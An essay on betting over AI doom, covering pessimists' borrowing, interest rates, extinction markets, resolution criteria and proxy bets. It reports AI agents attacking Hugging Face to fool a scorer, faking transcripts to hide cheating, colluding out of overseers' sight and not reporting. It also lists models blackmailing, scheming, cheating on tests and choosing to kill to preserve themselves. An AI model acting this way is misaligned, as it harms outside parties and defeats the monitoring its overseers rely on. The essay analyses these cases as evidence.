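### Would a sincere pessimist borrow heavily?

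*AGI and the EMH*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), gives an example of the arithmetic behind Caplan's complaint that pessimists aren't borrowing massively. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise your income will stay the same. If you borrow $10 at no interest, you expect to repay only $5. The loan is attractive at any interest rate below 100 per cent.

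An obvious objection is that nobody will lend a pessimist enough. Banks lend against income and collateral, and a pessimist can't spend what she has pledged as collateral. Another commenter told Colbourn that he could borrow cheaply by selling his investments, keeping half the proceeds and investing the other half along with borrowed money. Colbourn answered that a 50 per cent fall in the market could wipe him out, and that he had not really heard of anyone doing this.

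A second difficulty is that extra spending soon adds little satisfaction. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling adds the same amount. On that assumption, a woman who will earn $50,000 a year for 40 years, and who thinks there is an even chance that everyone will die after the first five, would do best to spend about $89,000 a year for five years and, if she survived, about $44,000 a year afterwards. She would need to borrow $194,000, and even if she could do so without interest, the plan would be worth only as much to her as a permanent pay rise of just under 4 per cent. If she had to pay back double, as in the prepaid bets, borrowing would gain her nothing.

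By the same calculation, if she is 90 per cent sure that everyone will die after five years, she should spend about $235,000 a year for those five years, and the plan is worth as much to her as an 82 per cent pay rise. Caplan's argument is therefore a serious challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom within a few years. It is weak against someone who puts the chance at 50 per cent, and weaker still against someone who is sure of doom but has no idea when it will come. Even the near-certain pessimist would have to find a bank willing to lend more than $900,000 to a person earning $50,000 a year.

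Many pessimists also care about other people. A mother who thinks there is an even chance of doom has to consider that, if it doesn't come, her children will grow up in a house she has mortgaged to pay for holidays. She can't spend freely if she intends to repay the loan, and borrowing with no intention of repaying would defraud the lender.

Chow and colleagues have a better suggestion for people like her. They propose borrowing money and giving it to AI safety work, which they call "impatient philanthropy". Grilo's rule for when this makes sense is that a donor should invest now and give later if her investments will grow faster than the value of a donation falls. That value is what the money would achieve if the world survives, multiplied by the probability that it does. Colbourn thinks the value is falling very fast, and he has acted on that belief.

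Defenders of the pessimists also point to the Cold War, when plenty of people feared nuclear war without running up enormous debts. It would be strange to conclude that they were hypocrites or had been wrong to worry, so the comparison is a good argument against the idea that sincere fear must lead to reckless borrowing. But the fear did apparently lead some people to save less. Chow and colleagues cite a small set of papers finding lower saving among people who thought nuclear war more likely, though they warn that this research has severe limitations.

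They put more trust in studies of people who learn that their lives will be longer or shorter than they thought. In Malawi, when a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which lowers life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These people expected the world to go on after they died, so their reasons for saving differed somewhat from those of someone who expects extinction. Still, the evidence suggests that a sincere pessimist would put less into a pension or a long training, and checking for this would be fairer than checking whether she has borrowed all she can.

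### What interest rates show about the market

Chow and colleagues also applied the argument to everyone at once. If most people expected to be dead in ten years, few would save, and borrowers would have to offer very high interest to attract money. The same would happen if people expected AI to make them all rich, because they would have little reason to save. So real interest rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

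They start from a standard formula, the Ramsey rule *r* = *ρ* + *σg*, where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is economic growth and *σ* measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. *ρ* covers impatience and the risk of death. With *ρ* at 1 per cent and *σ* at 1, growth of 2 per cent a year gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent.

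At the end of 2022 the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 per cent. Chow and colleagues calculated that an even chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have raised that rate by 13 percentage points. No real rate in their data had gone above 5 per cent. They concluded that either investors gave very short timelines almost no chance, or the market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, someone who knew better could make a fortune by betting against government bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. They note that Christiano had written that he was, or had been, making this bet with 30-year bonds.

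Investors can expect AI soon without expecting it to kill them. In the model of Chow and colleagues, raising the chance that transformative AI is misaligned from zero to 100 per cent moves the interest rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) make the point more generally in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. In their model, extinction and limitless abundance have identical effects on asset prices because both make extra money worthless. Low interest rates are therefore evidence against the claim that investors expect AI to change everything, but they can't settle a disagreement over whether that change will be paradise or doom.

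Andrews and Farboodi also studied US bond yields around 15 major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. For most maturities, the typical yield fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point and stayed down for at least 15 trading days. In their model, this means investors lowered their growth expectations, their combined probability of doom and abundance, or both. They can't rule out that something else moved yields on those dates. If AI was responsible, the releases seem to have either reassured or disappointed investors, whereas a pessimist would have expected yields to rise.

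Several critics doubt that interest rates measure informed opinion about AI. *AGI and the EMH* takes its title from the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what the public knows, because anyone who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* replies that nobody can profit much from knowing that money is about to become worthless. A well-informed investor can save less and take more holidays, but it would take tens of millions of people saving less to move world interest rates. The post therefore compares interest rates to a poll of upper-middle-class consumers in America and Europe.

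A reader made a related point in reply to *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. Financial firms pay analysts to find mispriced shares, but nobody pays an analyst to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 or 10 per cent so that clients can decide whether to spend their savings.

The bond trade avoids this problem if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to enjoy the profits. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden takeover by AI would leave no such time. They say a pessimist can reasonably refuse the trade only if she expects events to move that fast and also doubts that investors will anticipate them. Some pessimists believe both, so their refusal is consistent with their views. A pessimist who expects years of visible upheaval first has less justification for refusing.

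Some investors who expect transformative AI soon are betting on it in other ways. A commenter called Carl wrote under *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* that he knew many who were buying AI shares because the returns were better than on a bet about interest rates. They also liked cheap 30-year mortgages. Their borrowing is a modest version of what Caplan says he never sees, though it doesn't prove that they expect doom, since they put some weight on futures in which property still matters.

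### Betting to be seen

These calculations leave out Colbourn's main motive, which was to signal that he was serious. He wanted people who were sure AI was no near-term threat to put up money too, and he thought the sum had to be significant because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet.

Comparing the bet with his alternative loan gives a rough idea of what he paid for the signal. If the world survives, the bet with Grilo costs him at least €5,800 more than borrowing at 10 per cent would have. Someone who gives survival an even chance expects to pay €2,900 of that, while someone who privately puts doom at 5 per cent expects to pay about €5,500. The signal therefore carries some information, because it costs a sincere pessimist less than someone who is pretending. But the difference is only about €2,600, and a campaigner who gives doom a low probability and has a publicity budget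 might well think the attention worth the full price.

The bet did get Colbourn attention. One commenter took the long discussion under Grilo's post as evidence that the bet had been good for him, even though he could have had far better odds. Another complained that "weird signaling stuff" makes bets a worse guide to what people believe. The commenter who had called such bets slightly harmful had the same worry about prediction markets with few traders. They considered the investor Balaji Srinivasan's bet that bitcoin would reach $1 million in 90 days an even worse example. Srinivasan conceded that bet in 2023.

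A bettor's desire for publicity can distort the price of a doom bet, but we can tell in which direction. A pessimist who wants publicity will accept worse terms than her beliefs justify, so she may think doom is less likely than the break-even probability. Her opponent may want publicity too, in which case he is less confident of being repaid than the terms suggest.

Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* suggests that people could stake reputation and time instead of money. Someone who publicly predicts disaster gains influence if events start to go that way. Making such a prediction is easy and needs no counterparty, but this also makes it weak evidence. A pundit can usually revise a wrong date, and nobody would survive extinction to credit a correct prediction.

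### Markets on extinction

Even a prediction market, which seems not to depend on two individuals and their motives, would not give a reliable probability of extinction. Suppose a market sells Yes shares, which pay $1 if humans are extinct in four years, and No shares, which pay $1 if they are not. On most questions, the price of Yes is a reasonable estimate of the probability, because anyone who thinks it is too low can buy shares and expect a profit. But someone who buys Yes on extinction can't collect if she is right, so a share she plans to hold to the end is worth nothing to her, whether she thinks the probability of extinction is 1 per cent or 60 per cent.

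She might hope to sell it at a higher price once other people become frightened. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* illustrates the problem with an imaginary machine that pays $100 one day after transformative AI arrives, when money no longer matters. The machine is worthless to whoever owns it on the last day, so nobody should pay for it the day before, or the day before that, and so on back to the present. An earlier buyer can profit only by selling to someone more foolish. The same reasoning applies to an extinction share, which is worthless to its last owner because that person is dead when it pays out.

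Traders who buy No win whenever anyone survives to be paid. They push the price of Yes down even if they think extinction quite likely, because they would have no use for the money if they were dead. They won't push it to zero, because their money is tied up until the market resolves. If they can earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, $1 in four years is worth about 82 cents today, and they won't pay more than that for a No share. The price of Yes could therefore be anywhere up to 18 cents without giving anyone a reason to correct it. Traders could produce a price of 10 per cent whether they think extinction is impossible or more likely than not.

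A bank could create a more elaborate bet for a rich client. Strange Loop Canon imagines an "AI Collapse Linked Note" for a customer with a few million dollars, which would be complicated and expensive but possible. The note could pay out after a collapse that the bank and the customer survive, but for extinction it has the same defect as the $1 share.

Organisers can remove some of the bias by cancelling a market before its deadline. Suppose they ask whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 but promise to cancel the market at the end of 2030 and return every stake. Buyers of No can no longer win just by surviving until the deadline, so they have less reason to push the price of Yes towards zero. But everyone alive at the end of 2030 gets their money back whatever they predicted, so the price is effectively the result of an opinion poll in which people leave a deposit.

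The organisers could restore a reward by paying everyone according to the last price before cancellation. A trader would then make money by guessing what other traders will think in 2030. If she expects doom to come without warning, she should sell Yes shares whenever the price is above what she expects calm traders to pay at the end of 2030, even if she is certain they are wrong.

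## Defining "doom" and "hard to align" so that a judge can rule

A bet on AI doom needs resolution criteria, the written rules by which a judge decides who has won. Disputes can arise only if someone survives, but some outcomes with survivors are terrible, so the criteria must say which of them count as doom. Such criteria are hard to write for doom and harder for alignment.

### The clauses of the 2017 bet

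Yudkowsky tried to settle such cases in advance in the terms that Caplan published. His first rule was that Caplan wins if any biological humans are left on the Earth's surface, so a handful of survivors would be enough. One reader, Mark Bahner, thought this made the bet easy for Caplan to win, since even a nuclear war started by an AI would not make him lose, though it would end the world Bahner wanted to live in. Another reader suggested a film in which Caplan leads the last human resistance just to delay extinction until 2030 and keep his perfect record. Such a delay would work under the terms, because Yudkowsky would still owe $200 if AI had killed all but a few thousand people and was sure to kill the rest in January.

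The word "biological" also creates a problem, because some futurists expect people to copy their minds into computers, which they call uploading. If everyone did this willingly, no biological humans would remain, but nobody need have lost anything they valued. Yudkowsky therefore added a second condition for the world to count as having ended. An AI outside human control must also be diverting the vast bulk of humanity's "cosmic resource endowment" to things of little humane value. The endowment is all the matter and energy that humanity and its descendants might one day reach and use. If contented uploads were spreading across the galaxy instead, Caplan would win.

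In doubtful cases, a third party acceptable to both men decides, giving the most weight to what happens to the endowment. This judge is hard to picture, because he rules only if no biological humans are left on the Earth's surface, and so must be an upload or live underground or in space. He must also forecast what will happen to most of the reachable universe.

Yudkowsky explained that he actually cares about the endowment, but he agreed not to count it in the case where it would matter most to a bettor who is still alive. As long as humans are living on Earth, Caplan has "unambiguously won", regardless of what an AI is doing with the stars.

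Another clause separates misalignment from misuse. If a person controls an AI, wants to end the world in a specific way and succeeds, the AI has done what its user intended, and Caplan wins. If somebody builds an AI and turns it loose because that seems a great idea, Caplan does not win. The distinction matters to anyone who wants the bet to be about alignment, but it could hardly ever affect who gets the money. If the user killed everyone, Caplan would be dead and unable to collect. If the user survived on Earth, Caplan would already have won under the first rule, because the user is a biological human.

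The last hard case is a world that has ended without anyone noticing. We might be living in a computer simulation, or an AI might have taken control and be deceiving everybody. Yudkowsky ruled out using either possibility as an excuse not to pay in 2030. Under the bet, the world has not ended if everyone still seems to be here and nothing like AGI is definitely known to have happened.

A judge can rule only on what he can observe, which can put the pessimist at a disadvantage. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, summarises a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which an AI called Sable secretly copies itself and starts a plague. The plague lasts for years and nobody suspects an AI. If the deadline fell during the plague, the optimist would win the bet, even though the takeover was going as the pessimist had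 feared.

### Counting people instead

Colbourn and bruce avoided most of this in 2025 by setting a population threshold. Colbourn owes each instalment if more than one billion biological humans are alive on the day it is due. If the world's population is 8.3 billion, the figure Kraus gives, about 88 per cent of people would have to die before Colbourn no longer owed the money. Nick Laing, who offered a similar deal for half the money, was willing to raise the threshold to five billion. He doubted this would make much difference, because he thought a fall to five billion would probably continue to one billion.

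A headcount is much easier to judge than the future of the galaxy. But Colbourn's debt disappears whatever causes the deaths, so the deed covers every kind of catastrophe, not just AI. The debt would also disappear if everyone happily uploaded their minds, which Yudkowsky's terms handle properly.

| What happens before the deadline | 2017 terms | 2025 deed | Deed with a 5 billion threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
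| Unaligned AI kills everyone | Pessimist owes nothing | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| Unaligned AI kills nine people in ten | Owes | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| Unaligned AI kills half of humanity | Owes | Owes | Owes nothing |
| A natural pandemic kills nine people in ten | Owes | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| Everyone lives, but AI takes control for good | Owes | Owes | Owes |
| Everyone willingly uploads and flourishes | Owes | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |

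If AI killed half of humanity, both Yudkowsky and Colbourn would still have to pay. That is strictly fair, because the survivors might recover, and then there would have been neither extinction nor a permanent loss of humanity's future. But nobody would conclude that the optimist had understood AI better. The parties could reduce this problem by scaling the repayment with the surviving population, so that a pessimist who promised $200 would owe about $100 if half of humanity had died.

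Disempowerment is harder to deal with. *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that losing control of powerful systems could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, and perhaps lead to permanent human disempowerment. People might live on, even comfortably, with no say in what happened to them or their descendants. That is doom by the broader definition, but the pessimist would have to pay under every contract in the table. He would also have to pay under Grilo's bet, since Colbourn or an heir would be alive.

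Nobody could tell at the deadline whether the loss of control was permanent. A judge would also need to know how much control AI systems must have for the loss to count. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out a large continuum between a powerless agent and one that could easily take over the world. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody could shut off like a simple tool, but which couldn't wipe out humanity either. They expect AI systems to spend time in this middle range. If they are right, the parties to a bet on disempowerment would have to agree on a threshold somewhere between the power of Microsoft and that of a world government, and the result could depend mostly on that choice.

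### Two probabilities in one bet

A perfect definition of doom still wouldn't make a dated bet into a test of how hard alignment is. If we ignore other ways for AI to cause doom,

P(doom by *T*) = P(superintelligence by *T*) × P(doom by *T*, given superintelligence by *T*).

Suppose Clara thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2030, but only a 10 per cent chance of doom by then if it arrives. David thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2030, but a 75 per cent chance of doom by then if it arrives. Both put the chance of doom by 2030 at 6 per cent, so they have nothing to bet about on that question, although they disagree about both of the probabilities behind it.

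A later deadline would reveal their disagreement. If both were 95 per cent sure that superintelligence would arrive by 2070, and kept their views about what would follow, Clara would put the chance of doom by then at about 10 per cent and David at about 71 per cent. They could bet on doom by 2070 if they were willing to wait more than 40 years.

Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction concerns the second factor, and they limit it to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". According to Kraus, they say little about when it might arrive, only that somebody will predictably build it at some point. A bet with a 2030 deadline therefore tests their main thesis only if somebody builds a superintelligence before then. Even if somebody does, the parties could disagree about whether the builders had used anything like the techniques of 2025.

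The second factor also has several parts. Kraus argues that the case for doom depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. Someone could think that four in five superintelligences would be misaligned but only a quarter of those would succeed, which gives a 20 per cent chance of doom. A bet on extinction would make that person look like a moderate, even though they think alignment is very hard.

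Kraus gives some reasons a takeover might fail. Cheap language models could watch a powerful system's memories and messages for signs of malice, laboratories could improve their security, and billions of other capable AI agents might obstruct it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we wouldn't know how to keep those other agents on our side either, so they might conspire with one another and leave us out. If they are right, we can't rely on the other agents to prevent a takeover, and the chance that one succeeds is much higher than a quarter. How likely a person thinks a takeover is therefore depends partly on how hard they think alignment is, which makes the two hard to bet on separately.

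### Why survival proves little about alignment

If Caplan wins his bet against a famous pessimist and collects his $200 in 2030, his win will be only weak evidence that the pessimists were wrong about alignment, though many people will probably say that they were. For example, on a hard view of alignment, superintelligence leads to doom nine times in ten, and on an easy view it does so one time in ten. If both views give a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives before 2030, early enough for any doom to follow by then, the chance that humanity survives until 2030 is 91 per cent on the hard view and 99 per cent on the easy one.

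The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one view divided by its probability under the other. Here it is 0.91/0.99, or about 0.92, so someone who began with even odds should put the hard view at about 48 per cent after Caplan's win. If superintelligence had arrived early in the period and everyone was still alive at its end, the ratio would be 1/9, and the same person should put the hard view at 10 per cent. Nearly all the information therefore comes from whether superintelligence existed, which doesn't affect who wins the bet.

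Superintelligence may fail to arrive because it is harder to build than people expect, or because somebody stops it. Stopping it looks less far-fetched than it did in 2017. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, read the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that the letter raised humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points, and agreed. Their estimates of doom fell because they now thought governments more likely to slow AI development, not because the letter made alignment technically easier.

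Kokotajlo's group has described two possible agreements between governments. Under "Plan S", the leading countries stop advancing AI and try to solve alignment with ordinary human research. If that kept everyone safe until the bet's deadline, the optimist would win without anyone having tested alignment on a superintelligence. Under "Plan A", the countries slow down together and use AI systems for alignment research, then reach superintelligence within a decade or two. If Plan A worked, an optimist could say that serious efforts had succeeded, as he predicted, while a pessimist could answer that success had taken an international treaty and perhaps 20 years of work, which is what he meant by hard.

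To prevent a later dispute, a bet on alignment would have to specify the effort as well as the result. The parties might agree, for example, that alignment counts as easy only if a company aligns its AI without delaying its product by more than a year. If difficulty instead means how often serious efforts fail, the bet would have to cover several efforts, since one success or failure can't establish a rate.

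### A bet on what an unaligned machine would do

Yudkowsky's 2008 bet with the commenter entirelyuseless was $10 against an inflation-adjusted $1,000 if the world survives a "nonaligned superintelligent AI". It comes closer to the second factor because it has no deadline.

The bet's price still depends on how likely an unaligned superintelligence is ever to exist. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if there is a 1 per cent chance that he will have to pay. If he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such a machine will ever arrive, he should take the bet only if he puts the world's chance of surviving it below 2 per cent. If the payment comes after 40 years and he can earn 5 per cent a year above inflation, the $1,000 costs him only about $142 in 2008 money. He could then take the bet even if he put the chance of survival as high as 14 per cent.

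Because this bet starts from an AI that is already unaligned, it also doesn't measure how hard alignment is, or how often serious attempts at it would fail. Two people could agree that an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone and still disagree about whether we are likely to build one.

The word "nonaligned" is also ambiguous, and the commenter's one-sentence summary doesn't specify which meaning a judge should use. The commenter was quite certain that any future AI would be nonaligned and that the world would not end, and thought the main uncertainty was whether superintelligence would arrive at all. If "nonaligned" means only that the machine doesn't perfectly share human values, he may be right that every AI qualifies, and he could collect $1,000 even if a superintelligence's values differed only slightly from ours. If it means that the machine would destroy us given the chance,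 Yudkowsky could argue that any superintelligence we survive must have been aligned, so he could never lose the bet.

The question *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* on Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions with play money, is a more careful attempt to write a conditional contract. It takes effect when AI systems at least as generally capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, earn a larger share of world output than human workers, according to a credible estimate. If everyone dies within the next 24 months, the question is void. Otherwise, traders win or lose depending on whether Yudkowsky publicly and unambiguously admits that he was wrong about doom.

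An economist can estimate shares of income, so this trigger is far easier to judge than the arrival of superintelligence, but the two are different events. Thousands of narrow systems could earn most of the world's income without any one being able to outthink humanity, and Yudkowsky could then fairly say that his prediction hadn't been tested yet. The market's outcome also depends on his willingness to apologise, so its price of 46 per cent in one copy of the page could mean that traders doubted his theory and trusted his honesty, or the reverse.

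### The same models as evidence for both sides

If we can't observe superintelligence yet, perhaps we can learn something from the systems we have. Yudkowsky and Soares do appeal to them in the online supplement to their book, which Barnett and colleagues quote. It lists six kinds of case:

- Claude Opus 4, a model from the company Anthropic, blackmailed, schemed, wrote worms and left itself messages.
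- Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Language models drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say this looks just like what their "alien drives" theory predicts, and contrasts sharply with the view that it is easy to make AI nice. According to their theory, training gives a system strange goals that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful.

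Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply that every item on the list is distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a real person. They think the cases fit a "human drives" theory better. They also think such behaviour is rare, since most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic.

They have a good point about the word "alien". A model that learned from human writing can blackmail or flatter because humans do, so these cases are weak evidence of motives unlike ours. But a humanlike motive can still be one the makers didn't intend. Anthropic didn't want Claude to cheat on coding tasks, so Claude would be just as misaligned if it cheated the way a lazy student does. Barnett and colleagues argue that we should accept superintelligent AI if it is morally similar to people, given that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent. But that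 similarity offers limited reassurance, because some people would do terrible things if nobody could stop them.

The two sides also disagree about what a model's good behaviour proves. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendliness tells us little, because companies train models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would apply to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but they argue that it would be foolish to think so without specific evidence.

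Bad behaviour by a model can reasonably count as stronger evidence than good behaviour. Suppose a company's next model has a 50 per cent chance of causing a scandal if alignment is hard, and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. A scandal is then five times as likely on the hard view. The absence of a scandal is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, times as likely on the hard view, which is weaker evidence in the other direction. A pessimist who counts the scandals must also count the releases without one, though he may give each of them less weight. The two sides have not agreed on any such figures, which is partly why Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable.

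In its June progress report, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. By then, a pessimist would already have won a bet about "deceptive behaviour" but lost one about "seeking power".

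### How a 2025 contract would have scored the Hugging Face break-in

A month later, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, or flag, as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another discovered a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

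Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way. They soon worked out how to generate the correct flags anyway, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained commands that an agent had faked, apparently as small tests of a way to hide cheating.

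The incident has no effect on any of the doom bets, because nobody died. But if a pessimist and an optimist had bet in 2025 on whether AI would turn out to be dangerously misaligned by the end of 2026, the result would depend on the wording of their contract.

If the bettors had required serious harm, the optimist would probably win on the Hugging Face break-in. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but the company had found no evidence of changes to its public models. It was still checking whether the break-in had affected its partners' or customers' data. The reported harm is far below a contract threshold of, say, $100 million in damage.

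If they had bet only on whether an AI would knowingly break its instructions and attack an outside company, the pessimist would win easily. The agents' instructions limited them to the specified flaw. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside its assignment but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful of agents considered telling OpenAI, and none did. OpenAI described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

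A more ambitious contract might have been about whether an AI would pursue goals of its own, but the parties could argue for months over whether it had. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Alexander discusses the objection that the AI was only doing what it was told, since OpenAI had asked it to solve the problem. He replies that misalignment was always going to work like this, because the AI in the paperclip example also does what somebody told it to do.

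The objection also doesn't easily explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues describe "recruiters" that looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. The agents that volunteered were no longer simply trying to get a good mark. But an optimist could answer that they had come to treat requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained in collaboration, which might explain why they did so.

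The incident doesn't settle the dispute about alien drives either. The agents got excited, appealed to honour and went along with their peers, much like students who have started cheating on an exam together. But they also broke into a real company to pass a test they could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

A contract about "rogue AI" would also be hard to judge. Alexander reports that Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The agents got out to the internet and ran commands on a customer's machine at another company. They also tampered with their transcripts, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, their stated aim was always to trick the automated scorer, not people. A judge might rule that the agents had evaded control, because people could have read the same tampered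 transcripts, or that evading control requires the intention to do so.

At least one relevant criterion existed in 2025. OpenAI's safety framework, updated that April, sets a "critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws, "of all severity levels", in many hardened critical systems without human help. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) reports that, according to AI safety experts, the incident showed OpenAI's models had reached this level, and Platformer thought that seemed to be the case. But an opponent could question whether Hugging Face is a critical system, and whether attacking one company is enough to meet a standard that requires many systems. Even a clear ruling would only establish the model's abilities, and a bet on alignment is about what the model tries to do.

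A judge would also have had to wait for the investigation. Alexander's first post, written soon after the news broke, said the AI had attacked Hugging Face because it thought the answers might be there. The later investigation found that the agents cared more about the scorer than about the answers. If the contract had depended on motive, parties who settled in July would have relied on the wrong facts.

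A judge also could not have established the facts alone. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI set the dates they examined and could redact the report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. One commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong praised their work but denied that the report was truly independent.

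Their investigation also left out the questions that matter most for alignment difficulty, which are how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Another commenter blamed ExploitGym itself, because its makers estimate that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to exploit as intended, and impossible tasks are well known to make agents cheat. The incident is much stronger evidence that alignment is hard if the same agents would have behaved this way in ordinary work than if impossible tasks explain most of what happened, in which case better tests might prevent a repeat.

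Even people who agree on the facts disagree about what follows from them. Alexander understood Cowen to be reassured that the first serious case had done so little harm. He compared this to being reassured about early cancer because its first symptom is only a mild cough. The comparison persuades people who already believe that the danger grows as AI improves. Doctors know how cancer usually develops because they have seen millions of cases, but Cowen and Alexander disagree about how misalignment develops.

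The two sides might not have given different odds on the incident beforehand. Alexander thought it followed from years of AIs cheating on tests and recent advances in hacking. Eight months before it happened, Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which an AI games the way people score it, as one of the most plausible future risks. Both could have said in 2025 that AI agents would probably cheat on a test in some alarming way, and then neither would have had a reason to bet.

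## Betting on an earlier event: Christiano, Yudkowsky and the Mathematical Olympiad

Two people who can't usefully bet on doom may still be able to bet on a proxy event, an earlier, observable event that their deeper disagreement leads them to give different probabilities. Everyone is still alive to settle the bet, and the result comes while people can act on it. But the two sides often expect the same thing to happen, as they might have with the Hugging Face break-in.

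### How much one event can show

Suppose a pessimist about AI gives an event a 60 per cent chance of happening by next year, and an optimist gives it a 20 per cent chance. An observer then multiplies her odds on the pessimist's view by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.6/0.2, or 3, if the event happens and 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, if it doesn't.

The ratios of independent events multiply, so forecasters often convert them into bits, which add. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so one bit doubles the odds and two bits quadruple them. The pessimist in this example would gain about 1.6 bits if the event happened, and the optimist would gain one bit if it didn't.

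These figures measure the two theories only if the probabilities come from the theories. Suppose the pessimist said 60 per cent because he knows an engineer at the company. If the event happens, his theory of AI deserves little of the credit, because another pessimist without that contact might have said 20 per cent.

### The search for a disagreement

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff, the period in which AI goes from a useful technology to transforming the world. Alexander summarised the debate for outsiders in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so a four-year doubling would require growth of about 19 per cent a year, which everyone would notice. Yudkowsky expected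 roughly ordinary growth until an AI crossed some threshold, after which the world would end abruptly. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Takeoff speed matters to alignment because a gradual takeoff would leave time to test weaker systems, learn from their failures and involve governments. In an abrupt takeoff, researchers would need a solution in advance, without trial and error on systems close to the dangerous one.

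Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, and let Yudkowsky choose. Yudkowsky's claim that reality keeps surprising people like Christiano frustrated him, and he wanted them both to record forecasts so that they could have a better argument in five years. Yudkowsky replied that both of them would predict the near future by extending the same trends. Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the worlds they expected "look the same until you are dead", because Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until we suddenly die.

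They still spent hours looking for a question, in online chats and in comments under each other's posts. These are some they considered:

| Possible event | Why they did not bet on it |
|---|---|
| World output doubles within four years before the world ends | They disagreed, but Yudkowsky could hardly win until the end was in sight |
| Somebody spends $10 trillion training one AI model | Christiano expected this only after humanity had already faced the danger |
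| Fairly ordinary programmers earn $10 million a year | Christiano did not expect many programmers ever to earn so much |
| Almost all AI profits come from areas that were nearly as profitable a few years earlier | Yudkowsky expected surprises in the technology, but not necessarily in profits |
| A computer proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, before world growth reaches 7 per cent a year | Christiano would not have found this very surprising, and Yudkowsky worried that growth might speed up without AI |
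| A new method matches the best machine translation with a tenth of the computing power | They disagreed, but doubted that anyone would publish the figures needed to judge it |

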